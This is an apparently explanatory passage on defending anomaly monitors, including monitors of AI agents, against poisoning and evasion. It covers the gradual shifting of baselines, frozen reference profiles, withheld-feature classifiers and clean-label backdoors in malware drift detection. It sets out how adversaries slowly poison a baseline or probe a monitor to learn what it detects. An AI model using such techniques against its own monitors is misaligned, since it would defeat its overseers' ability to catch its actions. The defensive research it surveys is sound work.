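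An adversary who plans to flood one route through the network first sends junk traffic along it, especially when the route is already busy. The junk traffic adds variation in the direction of the future flood. PCA then learns that direction as normal, so the flood no longer stands out.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives the full results for Abilene, a research network in the United States. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. After an attacker added junk traffic for one week, raising average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, could raise the miss rate to 38% with the same increase in traffic.

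An attacker who poisons the detector over several weeks can increase traffic in smaller steps. When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks. Achieving the same miss rate in a single week would have required a sudden increase of about 18%. When traffic grew by 15% a week, the detector missed over 70% of floods. At growth rates of up to 5%, it discarded only about 5% of the junk traffic before retraining.

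Nelson used simulated traffic for the multi-week tests because the real traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector often performed badly even without an attack. The simulated traffic had daily and weekly cycles but no long-term drift, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a real network, where the detector would also have to distinguish poisoning from legitimate change.

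ANTIDOTE, the more robust detector that Rubinstein and colleagues propose, replaces the variance in PCA with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, it is 1 and stays 1 if the 12 becomes 1,000, while the standard deviation rises from 1.6 to about 443. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to set its alarm threshold.

For the same amount of junk in one week, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the original detector. When traffic on the attacked links grew by 2% a week for ten weeks, ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20% of floods, while the original missed more than half. Faster growth eventually worked against the adversary, because ANTIDOTE discarded more of the junk as abnormal. Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE was nearly as accurate as the original.

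A median stays stable only while most of the data are clean. Nelson found that adding a constant amount of junk at random times, which shifted roughly half the data, was as effective against ANTIDOTE as cleverer schemes. Those schemes were designed to defeat ordinary PCA, and Nelson leaves open how well ANTIDOTE would withstand one designed to defeat it.

### A frozen reference beside the adaptive one

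An adversary cannot gradually shift a baseline that the monitor never updates. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) describes a network defense that records a fixed profile of normal traffic at startup and compares a sliding window of later traffic with that profile.

A frozen baseline raises more false alarms when legitimate traffic changes. In the megabyte example, with a standard deviation of 15, the original baseline flags about 0.09% of ordinary tasks. If new customers raise the average from 100 to 130 megabytes, it flags about 9%. The team would soon ignore the alarms or widen the radius, and either would help an adversary.

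A team can use both baselines, the adaptive one to evaluate individual tasks and the frozen one to measure how far the adaptive center has moved. If the team reviews the records whenever the two centers differ by 10 megabytes, the adversary in the earlier example triggers a review after 20 tasks, long before the monitor accepts 200 megabytes. The new customers would trigger a few reviews as the average rose, instead of an alarm on every eleventh task. After each review, the team can freeze a new reference if the change was legitimate.

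The reviewers still have to distinguish legitimate change from poisoning, and do so repeatedly. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and partly adversarial. If reviewers approve a series of small poisoned changes, the frozen reference also shifts, but in larger steps than a continuously updated baseline. Keeping the original reference for comparison would reveal the total change. Even with a baseline that never moves, some changes are too small to detect before the next false alarm.

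A limit based on something other than past behavior avoids part of this problem. *ConfGuard* (2026) tests a fixed physical limit on sensor readings for language model agents that help maintain industrial machines. It compares this limit with learned defenses, including a detector that measures distance from the average of normal data. That detector stopped every attack that used one fixed alteration of the readings, but an attacker who adapted to its threshold got past it. Only the physical limit guaranteed in advance a bound on how far an adaptive attacker could go. The attacker altered the readings and not the baseline, so the experiment tests evasion and provides little evidence about poisoning. Many agent behaviors have no physical limit, though a team could set a fixed rule, such as a maximum amount of data per task.

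### Withheld features

An adversary who can see which actions a monitor blocks can learn what it detects. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, split the input features between two classifiers. Only the first makes the visible decisions, so probing cannot reveal how the second works. An adversary who learns to fool the first will usually fool the second only partly, so the two will start to disagree more often, which triggers the alarm.

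The adversary may know that all the features exist, but probing does not reveal that the withheld ones matter. For an agent, the visible classifier might use the amount of data sent and the number of tool calls, while the hidden one uses the recipients and the time of day.

Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attacks on four datasets, including phishing websites and mouse movements that distinguish people from bots. The table gives the range of accuracy across the datasets. Accuracy is measured over the whole stream, and the attack began halfway through.

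| Response to the attack | Accuracy | Records that people had to label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69–74% | None |
| Hidden classifier, with features split again after the attack | 91–97% | 2.5% |
| Checking the accuracy of every decision | 94–98% | 100% |

An earlier detector of theirs, which counts uncertain decisions, missed all four attacks because the simulated adversary used only inputs that the classifier labeled with high confidence.

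The method also protects its baseline by learning the normal rate of disagreement from the original training data and updating it only after people have labeled new records and confirmed that accuracy fell. These simulations kept legitimate behavior constant, so they do not measure how often ordinary change would cause a false alarm. The data must also contain enough information for both classifiers to be accurate using separate features. Splitting the features again after an attack improved accuracy by about two percentage points on average, but it moves some hidden features into the visible classifier, where a persistent adversary could learn about them.

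An attacker can poison a classifier's training data even when the labels are correct. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a system in which a drift detector selects the most unusual files, analysts label them, and the classifier retrains on them. An attacker can submit harmless files that contain a chosen pattern. The analysts correctly label them harmless, and the classifier may learn to treat the pattern as a sign of safety, which creates a backdoor for malware that contains it. To use the backdoor, the attacker must also keep the malware from looking unusual enough for the drift detector to select it. Yang and colleagues found that some attacks that worked on the classifier did not work well on the drift detector.
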